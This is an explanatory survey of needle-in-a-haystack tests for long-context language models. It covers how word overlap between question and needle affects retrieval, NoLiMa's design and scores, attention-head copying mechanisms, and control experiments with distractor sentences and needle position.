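# Literal word matching and retrieval by meaning in needle-in-a-haystack tests of language models

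## How needle tests work and where matching words can help

A needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, measures how well a language model can find one piece of information in a long text. The tester hides a short sentence (the needle) in a mass of unrelated writing (the haystack), gives the whole text to the model and asks a question that only the needle answers. The tester then repeats this with longer haystacks and with the needle nearer the top or the bottom. The resulting grid of scores shows the lengths and depths at which the model starts to miss the needle.

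Models have become very good at the ordinary form of this test. In that form, though, the question usually repeats words from the needle, which may help the model find it. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all the shared words and saw accuracy fall steeply as the text grew. Other researchers have looked inside models for the components that find the needle, and the best-known candidates are ones that copy words. Retrieval by copying might explain why models fail on reworded questions, but that depends on which words have to match which.

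### From the Dolores Park sandwich to random codes

Greg Kamradt ran the best-known version of the test in November 2023, first on OpenAI's GPT-4 and about two weeks later on Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the haystack was made up of essays by the investor Paul Graham. According to the project page, *Needle In A Haystack*, the code places the needle at a chosen depth, asks the model to retrieve it, and then repeats the test for the other combinations of depth and length. Users can easily make variants by changing the needle, the question or the background text.

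Kamradt's result slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover 15 depths and 15 lengths for GPT-4, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the longer texts, GPT-4 began to miss the needle when it lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. The Claude 2.1 test used 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and accuracy fell progressively with length. These early results may have depended a good deal on details of the set-up. A user of OpenAI's forum, in the post *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, hid the same sentence in Graham's essays at lengths of 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, and GPT-4 found it every time.

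By 2026, strong models had little room to improve on the ordinary test. *HISA* (2026), a paper on a form of attention that needs less computation, reports near-perfect retrieval for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 at every length and depth tested. The paper uses the test to check that this form of attention does not harm the model's performance.

Newer models may have been trained on Kamradt's sandwich sentence. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) therefore replaces it with a sentence that gives a long random string as "the magic word", and asks "What is the magic word?" *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) does the same with a "secret passphrase" of five random characters. A random string ensures that a correct answer comes from the text and not from the model's memory, but the question still shares words with the needle. "What is the magic word?" contains every word of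 its needle except the answer, and searching for "magic word" in a word processor would find the place. The obvious question for Kamradt's needle, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", repeats nearly half of the needle's words.

### How a model reads and copies

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. A token is not always a whole word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an uncommon word such as the name Ralph may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Two occurrences of a word that look identical on the page can therefore be split into different tokens, so the term "literal match", meaning the same word or token in two places, is slightly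 imprecise.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, and its layers read from these lists and add to them. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A mid-sized model has around a thousand attention heads.

Each head gives every token it can read from an attention weight. The weights at any one position add up to 1, so whatever goes to one token is unavailable to the rest. When the head reads at position $j$ while the model is working on position $t$, it adds the following to the list at $t$:

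$$o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight, and the vector $v_j$ holds the information the head extracts from position $j$. The matrix $W_O$, which is learned in training and then fixed, converts that information into a form the rest of the model can use. The head's full output is the sum of these terms over all the positions it reads from.

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two halves along the lines of this formula. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets the attention weights, which determine where the head reads, by comparing a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier one. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes when it reads a given position. The two circuits are separable, so two heads with the same attention weights can pass on entirely different information. Gema, Alex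 and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the example of a head that reads at "Eiffel Tower" and writes towards "Yuki", the name of a person whom the text connects with the tower. A head in a late layer can do this because earlier layers may already have stored, at the position of "Tower", the information that the sentence is about Yuki.

The simplest thing an OV circuit can do is copy, which means raising the score of the token the head is reading. In a one-layer toy model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy to a significant degree.

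A copying OV circuit is useful only if the QK circuit directs attention to the right token. Induction heads are the best-understood case in which repeated tokens determine where attention goes. They complete the pattern [A][B]...[A] with [B]. When a token A has appeared before, the head reads the token that followed it and promotes that token as the next one. This requires two heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C A B, an example from the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a head in the earlier layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head attends to that position and promotes C.

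*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must raise that following token's score. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on memorised phrases; the rule works for any A and B.

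An induction head could solve a magic-word test without the model having to represent what a magic word is. Suppose the model begins its reply with "The magic word is", and the needle contains the same four words followed by the random string. The head matches on "is", or better, on the whole phrase, and makes the first piece of the string more likely to come next. That piece then becomes the token to match for the next one, and so on to the end of the string.

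Induction may not require an exact match. Olsson and colleagues also proposed a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier token only resembles the current one. If a model's attention heads can match "physician" with "doctor", the model could still find the needle when the question is reworded. Their evidence that induction heads do this broader kind of matching was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

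### Disabling heads to see what they do

A head can attend to the needle even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that head. Researchers test for dependence with ablation, in which they disable the head and see what the model can no longer do. Some set the head's output to zero. Others replace part of its activity with an average over other inputs. Gema and colleagues note that this second method keeps the signals reaching later layers within their normal range.

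An ablation needs a comparison, since removing enough heads of any kind will harm a model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides one. It tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they could learn only from the sequence itself, and set the output of all induction heads to zero. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads lowered accuracy slightly or hardly at all, so these two models needed the induction heads in particular. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so something else in it could do part of the task.

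That last result illustrates a general weakness of the method. Barez and colleagues warn that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, so a head can matter in normal operation even though the model still works without it. A second weakness, more relevant to needle tests, is that disabling a head's output removes both its reading and its writing. If accuracy collapses, the head was necessary for the task, but the collapse doesn't show whether the failure came from losing the head's ability to find the needle or its ability to copy from it.

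### One needle, several matches

The phrase "literal matching" covers three relations that an experimenter can vary separately. A **finding match** is a literal match between the question and the needle, which can help the model locate the needle. An **answer copy** is a literal match between the needle and the answer, so the model can produce the answer by copying it from the needle. A **misleading match** is a literal match between the question and an irrelevant sentence in the haystack.

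One needle in NoLiMa illustrates all of these. It reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The opera house is in Dresden, which the needle does not mention.

| Question | Finding match | Answer copy | Misleading match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives next to the Semper Opera House? | "lives next to the Semper Opera House" | "Yuki" | none |
| Which character has been to Dresden? | only "to" | "Yuki" | none |
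| Which character has been to Dresden? (with a newspaper article about Dresden mentioned elsewhere in the haystack) | only "to" | "Yuki" | "Dresden" |
| In which city does Yuki live? | "Yuki" | none (the answer is "Dresden") | none |

The question about the opera house is an ordinary needle question that shares seven consecutive words with the needle. The question about Dresden doesn't share those words, so the model must have learned in training that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, and must infer that someone who lives next door has been to the city. The answer to both questions is "Yuki", which the model can copy from the needle, so rewording the question removes only the word match that helps the model find the needle.

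NoLiMa removes the word overlap between needle and question, but not between needle and answer. Every NoLiMa question asks for the name of a character, and the needle always contains that name. Descriptions of such tests do not always make this distinction. Gema and colleagues, for example, write that the answer in NoLiMa may have no words in common with the needle.

The last row of the table, which is not a NoLiMa question, reverses the arrangement. The name "Yuki" leads the model straight to the needle, but the needle names no city to copy, so the model has to produce "Dresden" from its own knowledge. A copying head could help find this needle's subject but could not produce the answer.

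The misleading match comes from a control experiment in which Modarressi and colleagues kept the needle and the question the same but added an irrelevant sentence to the haystack: "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper." The only conspicuous word that the question shares with the text is "Dresden", which appears in the added sentence. A head whose QK circuit favours repeated tokens would attend to that sentence, which contains no name to copy. Long documents produce this situation naturally, since a text about a city tends to name it many times in passages irrelevant to the question.

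These distinctions raise two questions. The behavioural question is whether a model's accuracy depends on the finding match when the needle, the answer and the haystack stay the same. The mechanistic question is whether the heads that perform the answer copy explain that dependence. A yes to the first does not settle the second. Suppose a model names Yuki when asked about the opera house but fails when asked about Dresden. The same name was available to copy in both cases. The copying heads may rely on shared words to determine where they read, in which case the fault lies in their QK circuits and the copying itself is intact. Other heads may locate the needle before the copying heads act. Or the answer may travel by the Eiffel Tower route, through heads that read at "Semper Opera House" and write "Yuki" without copying the token they read.

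## NoLiMa: a needle test with almost no shared words

Modarressi and colleagues wanted a test that is easy for any model that makes the right association, but in which matching words doesn't help. Every NoLiMa needle, like the sentence about Yuki and the Semper Opera House, attaches one fact to one character. Its keyword (here "Semper Opera House") differs from the keyword in the question (here "Dresden"). Each step of stored knowledge that leads from one keyword to the other is called a latent hop.

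### Building the needles and haystacks

Some hops require knowledge of geography, and others require common sense. If the needle is that Yuki has been vegan for years, the model should be able to identify Yuki as the character who cannot eat fish-based meals. Some questions need two hops, such as those that use the state of Saxony instead of the city of Dresden.

The needles fall into five groups, each with its own sentence pattern in two word orders. The default order puts the character before the keyword, and the inverted order puts the keyword first, as in the opera house "is next to where Yuki lives". Each group has two to six sets of keywords, and some sets supply more than one question, which makes 58 question-needle pairs.

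Modarressi and colleagues drew the characters' names at random from a diverse pool, because a model may handle a name better or worse depending on how the name splits into tokens. They left out any name that occurred in the haystacks. They also made sure each needle keyword points to only one question keyword, and they opened the needles with a word such as "Actually" or "Then" to set them off from the sentence before.

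NoLiMa built its haystacks from ten openly licensed books. Models may have memorised such books, so the haystacks are not continuous text. To make each of the five haystacks, a program repeatedly picked a book at random and added a passage of under 250 tokens from it, until the haystack exceeded 60,000 tokens. The shuffling probably also makes the needle less conspicuous, since the subject already changes every couple of hundred tokens. In Kamradt's test, by contrast, the needle was a sentence about a sandwich in San Francisco, placed among an investor's essays.

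Modarressi and colleagues filtered out two kinds of text in ordinary books that could spoil the test. Words similar to the question's keyword could draw the model to the wrong place, and some passages could contain a rival answer, such as another character who has been to Dresden.

NoLiMa used Contriever, a model that represents texts with related meanings as similar vectors, to find distracting words in the haystacks. The researchers compared every haystack word with every question keyword and inspected the 20 most similar words for each keyword. They deleted the sentences containing any word that was too close to a keyword in meaning or spelling.

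To find rival answers, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the haystacks in overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters, about 250 tokens each. For each chunk and each question, the model either explained what answer the chunk might support or replied that there was none. One of the researchers checked the flagged passages and decided what to remove, and the process was repeated until nothing was left to remove.

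This filter works only if Llama 3.3 70B can recognise an answer in a text. To check this, the researchers placed each question's needle in 100 randomly chosen chunks, and the model detected it 99.8% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the models tested, and at 32K tokens (K stands for thousand) it answered only 42.7% of the questions correctly. Given its score on the check, it can't have failed because it lacked the necessary knowledge, such as where the Semper Opera House is. However, the two tasks used different prompts, and the filtering prompt asked for an explanation, which may have helped.

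Because the filtering removes misleading matches, NoLiMa's haystacks are kinder than most real documents.

At each length, the needle goes into 26 evenly spaced positions in each of the five haystacks. With 58 pairs, this gives

$$58 \times 5 \times 26 = 7{,}540$$

tests per length. The number is large, but the tests are far from independent, since they all come from the same 58 pairs and five sentence patterns. A model that lacked the knowledge for a single pair would fail 130 tests at every length and lose 1.7 percentage points.

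### Measuring the shared words

Modarressi and colleagues measured word overlap with ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers devised for grading automatic summaries. The simplest of them, ROUGE-1 precision, is the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text:

$$\text{ROUGE-1 precision} = \frac{\text{number of question words found in the relevant text}}{\text{number of words in the question}}$$

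"What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" has ten words, and Kamradt's needle contains all of them except "What", so the question scores 0.9. "Which character has been to Dresden?" has six words and shares only "to" with its needle, so it scores about 0.17. The question about fish-based meals shares no words with the needle about Yuki's diet and scores 0. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, so it is higher when the question repeats phrases from the needle.

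The comparison includes *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of 13 synthetic tasks, several of which are needle tests with random numbers or codes as answers. It also includes *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024), in which short statements such as "Mary traveled to the office" are scattered through the text of books, with questions such as "Where is Mary?" Two other tests in the comparison are ∞Bench, which has questions about very long documents, and HELMET, which has questions about collections of documents.

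| Test | Text compared with the question | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, open questions | whole document | 0.966 | 0.545 |
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | whole document | 0.946 | 0.506 |
| RULER, question answering | relevant document | 0.809 | 0.437 |
| HELMET, question answering | relevant document | 0.689 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary needle test | needle | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| RULER, single needle | needle | 0.571 | 0.461 |
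| BABILong, without book text | task statements | 0.553 | 0.238 |
| NoLiMa | needle | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The very high overlap scores for ∞Bench are less meaningful than they look, because a long document will contain most of the words in almost any question, whether or not those words are near the answer. The needle tests allow a fairer comparison because they measure overlap with only one or a few sentences. NoLiMa's score is about a thirteenth of the ordinary needle test's.

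ROUGE also counts every word equally, which makes RULER's needle questions look less literal than they are. One of them is "What is the special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text?" The needle has no counterpart to "mentioned in the provided text", which lowers the score. But it contains "special magic numbers for long-context", and a model needs only that phrase to find the needle by matching words.

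### Base score and effective length

A model could score low on a long text just because the question is too hard. Modarressi and colleagues criticize some earlier tests for this reason, including BABILong's counting task, on which models reached only 28% accuracy with no irrelevant text. They therefore measured each model's score on NoLiMa with short texts and compared its scores on longer texts with that baseline.

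The **base score** comes from texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. For each question-needle pair $i$, let $a_i(L)$ be the model's accuracy at length $L$, averaged over the haystacks. The base score takes each pair's best result at the three lengths and averages these over all the pairs:

$$B = \frac{1}{58}\sum_{i=1}^{58} \max\{a_i(250),\ a_i(500),\ a_i(1000)\}$$

The **effective length** is the longest tested length at which the model's overall accuracy stays above 85% of $B$.

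GPT-4o, for example, has a base score of 99.3, so its threshold is 0.85 × 99.3 = 84.4. It scored 89.2 at 8K but fell below the threshold at 16K, with 81.6. Its effective length is therefore 8K, although OpenAI says the model can take in 128K.

The base score uses each pair's best result, so it can be higher than the model's accuracy at any single length. This makes the threshold based on it a little strict. GPT-4o scored 98.1 at 1K, close to its base score of 99.3. GPT-4o mini has a base score of 84.9 but scored only 67.7 at 1K (perhaps two pages of text), already below its threshold of 72.2.

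Effective length is also a coarse measure, since each tested length is double the last and a fraction of a point can decide the outcome. Cohere's Command R+ missed its threshold at 1K by 0.3 points, while Llama 3.1 8B cleared its own by 0.5. And because the threshold depends on the model's base score, a model with a longer effective length isn't always more accurate. At 4K, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81.5 against 77.6), but only Claude passed, because Llama's higher base score gave it a higher threshold.

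### Results for the models of 2024 and 2025

All the models in the main comparison accept at least 128K tokens, according to their developers. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name. The last column gives accuracy at 32K tokens as a percentage of the base score, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Base score | Effective length | 1K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 32K as % of base |
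|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 8K | 98.1 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 2K | 94.2 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7 | 2K | 89.0 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5 | 2K | 91.0 | 71.2 | 62.7 | 51.8 | 43.2 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 2K | 86.4 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 52 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 92.4 | under 1K | 76.3 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 43.6 | 47 |
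| Command R+ | 90.9 | under 1K | 77.0 | 66.3 | 39.5 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87.9 | 2K | 86.1 | 73.3 | 51.5 | 32.6 | 18.7 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 4K | 85.4 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | under 1K | 67.7 | 44.1 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 13.7 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.7 | under 1K | 68.6 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 1K | 65.7 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.6 | 14.2 | 19 |

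Ten of these 12 models lost more than half of their base score by 32K tokens. Modarressi and colleagues' dataset page still gives that count, but their published abstract covers one more model and puts it at 11 of 13. The two exceptions are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the latter barely, keeping 52% of its base score. Google advertised a 2-million-token context for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a thousand times its effective length on NoLiMa.

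Scores fell gradually as the context grew longer. GPT-4o barely changed between 1K and 2K, then lost 2.3 points by 4K, another 6.5 by 8K, 7.6 by 16K and 11.9 by 32K. Llama 3.3 70B started lower and declined in a similar way. It's hard to tell from such curves where a model's usable range ends, and a test that stopped at 4K would have shown almost no effect of length on GPT-4o.

A good score in short texts did not guarantee a good one in long texts. Jamba 1.5 Mini and Command R+ had base scores within two points and were still close at 4K, but at 32K Jamba was right 43.6% of the time and Command R+ 7.4%. Larger models did not always do better either. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and had about the same base score, yet it did worse at 8K, 16K and 32K. Llama 3.1 8B did far worse than both, so size may help up to a point.

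In an appendix, Modarressi and colleagues extended the test to 128K tokens with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) turned off. At 64K and 128K they used 11 needle positions instead of 26, which leaves 3,190 tests per length. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 at 32K, ten points more than GPT-4o, and 64.7 at 128K, about five points below GPT-4o's score at 32K. GPT-4.1's scores still declined with length, but at much longer lengths than GPT-4o's. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts NoLiMa for models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and requires them to also cite the line that supports the answer.

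### The same model on three tests

Modarressi and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's effective lengths on NoLiMa and earlier tests to show how much harder NoLiMa is. They report 32K for RULER, but Hsieh and colleagues list 64K in the results table they maintain, because the model scored 88.4 at that length, above the 85.6 threshold.

| Test | What the score covers | Accuracy required | Effective length of Llama 3.1 70B |
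|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | average of 13 tasks | 85.6 | 64K |
| BABILong | questions that need one statement | 85 | 16K |
| NoLiMa | 58 question-needle pairs | 80.3 | 2K |

The scoring rules differ, but they don't explain the gap. RULER's threshold is fixed at the accuracy of the older Llama 2 7B at 4K. If NoLiMa used that threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's effective length would fall from 2K to 1K. If RULER instead used a threshold of 82.0, which is 85% of the model's score at 4K, the model's effective length on RULER would still be 64K. RULER's tasks aren't especially easy either. Besides needle tests, they include tracing a value through a chain of variables and finding the most common words in a list. Hsieh and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested did almost perfectly on the ordinary needle test but lost accuracy on the more complex tasks. Averaging only RULER's needle tests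 would probably widen the gap to NoLiMa.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, shows an even larger difference at a single length. It scores 87.8 on RULER at 32K, while *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a score of 4.0 on NoLiMa at the same length. However, different teams ran the two tests, and Qwen3-4B scored only 30.6 on NoLiMa even at 4K.

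The missing words may not explain all of this, because the tests differ in other ways. The most important difference is the latent hop. Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER so that models would need little knowledge from outside the text, whereas every NoLiMa question depends on such knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B can make the association in a short text, as its base score of 94.5 shows, but it might be less able to do so in a text of 32,000 tokens. The comparison can't separate that difficulty from the loss of a matching word.

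The prompts also give different amounts of help. RULER's prompts end with the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to continue them. This suits an attention head that completes repeated patterns, as in the magic-word example. BABILong's prompts contain worked examples, which Kuratov and colleagues say help models tell the short, uniform statements apart from the surrounding book text. But BABILong's one-statement tasks hide two to ten such statements, only one of which answers the question, so the model has to choose among similar sentences. NoLiMa has a single needle, and its filters have removed the passages most easily mistaken for it.

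RULER's question-answering results also show that shared words are not enough to make a task easy. In these tasks, the paragraph with the answer lies among other paragraphs from the same dataset. The question shares many words with the right paragraph (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.809). Yet as Hsieh and colleagues added more of the other paragraphs, Yi-34B's accuracy fell towards the level it had reached with no text at all. They put this down partly to "fuzzy matching" between question and paragraph, which is harder than finding an exact key. The other paragraphs may also share words with the question, in which case overlap would not single out the right one. To measure how much shared words help a model find the needle, an experimenter has to keep NoLiMa's needles and haystacks and change only the wording of the question.

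## Putting the matching words back: control experiments

Modarressi and colleagues tested the effect of shared words by putting some of them back into the questions in two controls on Llama 3.3 70B. Direct questions contain the needle's keyword, as in "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" Multiple-choice questions still ask who has been to Dresden, but they offer the name in the needle and three names from elsewhere in the haystack as options.

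| Length | Direct | One-hop | One-hop, four names offered | Two-hop | Two-hop, four names offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 98.3 | 84.1 | 98.7 | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| 16K | 98.5 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 42.7 | 94.6 |
| 32K | 98.5 | 56.2 | 93.1 | 25.9 | 87.2 |

The model answered direct questions as well at 32K tokens as at 8K. These questions have the same answer as the question about Dresden, so the model can evidently copy a name out of a text of that length. Offering four names to choose from also recovered most of the lost accuracy, even on two-hop questions.

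### What else the controls changed

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that literal matches make the task much simpler. The scores fit that conclusion, but each control changed something besides the matching words. Answering a direct question doesn't require knowing where the Semper Opera House is. The 42-point gap between direct and one-hop questions at 32K could therefore come from the missing word match, the need to make an association in a long text, or both.

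Multiple choice keeps the association between question and needle but narrows the candidates to four names. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gain. If the model found the answer as often as it did without the choices and otherwise picked one of the four names at random, it would score about 67 on one-hop questions at 32K and 44 on two-hop questions, well below the actual 93.1 and 87.2. The shortlist also changes the search, because the model can look up four names and check each for a connection to Dresden instead of searching 32,000 tokens for anything that bears on the city. The needle's name might also stand out for an unrelated reason, such as occurring only once in the text. A haystack that mentioned Yuki in an irrelevant sentence, with no needle, would show how often the model picks Yuki anyway.

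The multiple-choice scores hint that the difficulty lies in finding the right sentence. At 32K, two-hop questions score 30 points lower than one-hop questions without the names, but only 6 points lower with them. To check whether Yuki is the answer to a question about the state of Saxony, the model still has to connect the opera house with Saxony. It seems able to do that at 32K once a name has led it to the right sentence, though it may instead be eliminating the other three names.

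A cleaner experiment would keep the inference the same and change only the wording. Suppose the haystack states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and that Ana lives next to the Louvre. The tester asks either "Which character has been to Dresden?" or "Which character lives next to a building in Dresden?" Both questions require the model to know where the opera house is, but only the second repeats "lives next to" from the haystack. Ana's sentence also contains those words, so matching them isn't enough to find the answer.

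Plain synonyms would test the opposite case, where the wording changes but the model has almost nothing to infer. If the needle states that Yuki is a physician, the tester could ask for the physician or for the doctor. NoLiMa has few pairs of this kind. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 42 of NoLiMa's 58 question-needle pairs (72.4%) require knowledge from outside the text.

Translation is another way to remove shared words without adding an inference. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack*, keep the question in English and vary the language of the passage that answers it. The content stays the same, but the model needs to read the other language, and names and numbers in the passage may still match those in the question.

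The paired design already exists for search engines. *FormBench* (2026), which tests search in patents on chemical formulations, used GPT-4o to rewrite 1,500 queries so that they shared fewer words with their target passages. The share of a query's vocabulary that occurred in its target passage, weighted toward rarer words, fell from 0.687 to 0.264. The score of BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, fell by 77%, while the scores of six neural search models, which compare texts by learned representations, fell by between 43% and 52%.

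Rewording the queries cut the neural models' scores by about half, even though these models don't depend on exact words the way BM25 does. The rewritten queries may have been vaguer. Some of the drop after any rewording, including NoLiMa's, may therefore have little to do with literal matching, and an experimenter needs a comparison like BM25 against the neural models to tell how much.

### Grading the similarity of question and needle

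Chroma's researchers varied how closely the needle matched the question. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on two haystacks: Graham's essays and a collection of research papers. Each haystack had one question, such as "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and eight alternative needles that answered it with varying directness. The researchers measured each needle's similarity to its question with five embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and averaged the results. The averages ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way.

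In short texts, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the texts got longer, accuracy fell faster for low-similarity needles than for high-similarity ones. The same pattern appears in NoLiMa, but these questions need much less outside knowledge, so latent hops probably don't fully explain NoLiMa's results.

This doesn't show that shared words are the explanation. A needle that repeats the question's words will usually get a high similarity rating, but so will a close paraphrase, and Chroma did not vary shared words and similar meaning separately. The eight needles may also differ in other ways that matter, such as length. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, found that models do worse when the relevant passage is shorter, although their passages ranged from a single sentence to several paragraphs. With only two questions, an oddity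 in one could also affect half the results.

Chroma also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder notes in *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* that the company makes a vector database, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. However, Chroma published its code, and its main result agrees with NoLiMa's.

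Chroma's researchers also compared the original texts with versions in which they had put the sentences in random order, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled versions. The researchers don't explain why. This result counts against the guess that NoLiMa's shuffled haystacks make its needles harder to find, though the effect may be smaller there because NoLiMa shuffles whole passages rather than single sentences.

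### Matching words in the wrong place

The misleading-match experiment adds the newspaper sentence about Dresden. It comes closest to changing only the words, because the inference stays the same. Modarressi and colleagues placed the sentence at random between 20% and 80% of the way through the text, at least 20% of the text's length from the needle.

GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8K to 1K, and Llama 3.3 70B did even worse. The sentence lowered scores even in short texts, where GPT-4o's base score fell from 99.3 to 93.8 and Llama's from 97.3 to 84.4. Because effective length is relative to the base score, the fall from 8K to 1K is in addition to that loss.

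The added sentence almost certainly does harm because it mentions Dresden, since one more neutral sentence among thousands should make no difference. It is less clear whether the word itself or its meaning is responsible. Comparing it with a sentence about "the capital of Saxony", which has the same subject but not the shared word, would settle this. The experiment does show that the question's keyword can draw a model away from the needle, even when the sentence containing the keyword has no name to copy. It doesn't show that the lack of a finding match causes failures in clean haystacks.

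Later experiments suggest that similar text in general does more harm than random text. In *UNREAL* (2026), a paper on models that do their own retrieval, passages that a search picked as relevant lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew with more passages. Chroma's researchers wrote near-misses for their essay question, such as a tip from a college professor instead of a classmate. One near-miss lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. However, the needle in Chroma's test also shared most of the question's words, so the model had to choose between good matches.

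Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, shows which shared words matter. The needle gives a secret code for an everyday noun, as in "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the prompt ends with the same sentence, cut off just before the code. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B model gave the right code at least 96% of the time at every length up to 32K. This resembles Llama's flat score on direct questions.

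Liu then filled the same space with other sentences about secret codes. Accuracy fell little when these sentences gave codes for other nouns, although they shared nearly every word with the question, but it fell sharply when they gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across five small models was 97% or more without a conflicting sentence about the river and between 25% and 52% with at least one. Added sentences seem to do much more harm when they match the word that singles out the needle than when they share only a phrase common to many sentences.

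Part of the drop Liu reports is unavoidable, however. If a text gives two codes for the river, the model can't know which one the tester has in mind. At 32K there were about 50 rival answers on average, so choosing among them at random would be right about 2% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than that. NoLiMa's newspaper sentence is a fairer test of distraction because it contains no rival answer.

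### Word order and the needle's position

In NoLiMa, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both did worse on inverted needles, in which the keyword comes before the name, than when the name comes first.

Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to causal attention, which lets each position in a text draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", "Yuki" comes before the opera house, so the list of numbers the model stores at the opera house can include the name. A head that connects "Dresden" in the question with the opera house can then retrieve "Yuki" from the same position. In the inverted sentence, the opera house comes first, so the numbers stored there contain nothing about Yuki. The model must instead use what it has stored at the later position of "Yuki", where the link with Dresden is probably weaker.

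The explanation is plausible but untested, and the inverted needles differ from the default ones in wording as well as order. For example, "he has been vegan for years" becomes "a vegan guest". Comparing word orders in the multiple-choice version could test the explanation. The question there contains "Yuki", and an attention head that matches names would read from the position of "Yuki" in the needle. That position can hold information about the opera house only if the opera house came first. If the explanation is right, the inverted order should therefore lose its disadvantage or even become easier.

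Another experiment separates the effect of text length from that of the needle's distance to the question. The usual grid places needles at set percentages of the text, so this distance grows with the length. A needle halfway through is 500 tokens from the end of a 1,000-token text but 16,000 from the end of a 32,000-token one. Modarressi and colleagues therefore placed needles only within the last 2,000 tokens, using the same distances from the end for every text length.

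On one-hop questions, Llama 3.3 70B did worse as the needle moved back from the end through the last 2,000 tokens. On two-hop questions, accuracy hardly changed with the needle's position in that range, but it was lower at every position when the text was longer. Llama represents position by the distance between tokens, and the needle was placed at the same distances from the end at every text length. Distance therefore can't explain the two-hop decline, and the likely cause is the amount of other text. But all the extra text comes before the needle, so it might also affect what the model stores at the needle's tokens.

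Results from other tests differ on whether the needle's position matters. Chroma's researchers saw no notable effect across 11 needle positions, and *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) reports no clear trend in texts of 10,000 tokens. Bianchi and colleagues found that accuracy declined when a short relevant passage came later in the text.

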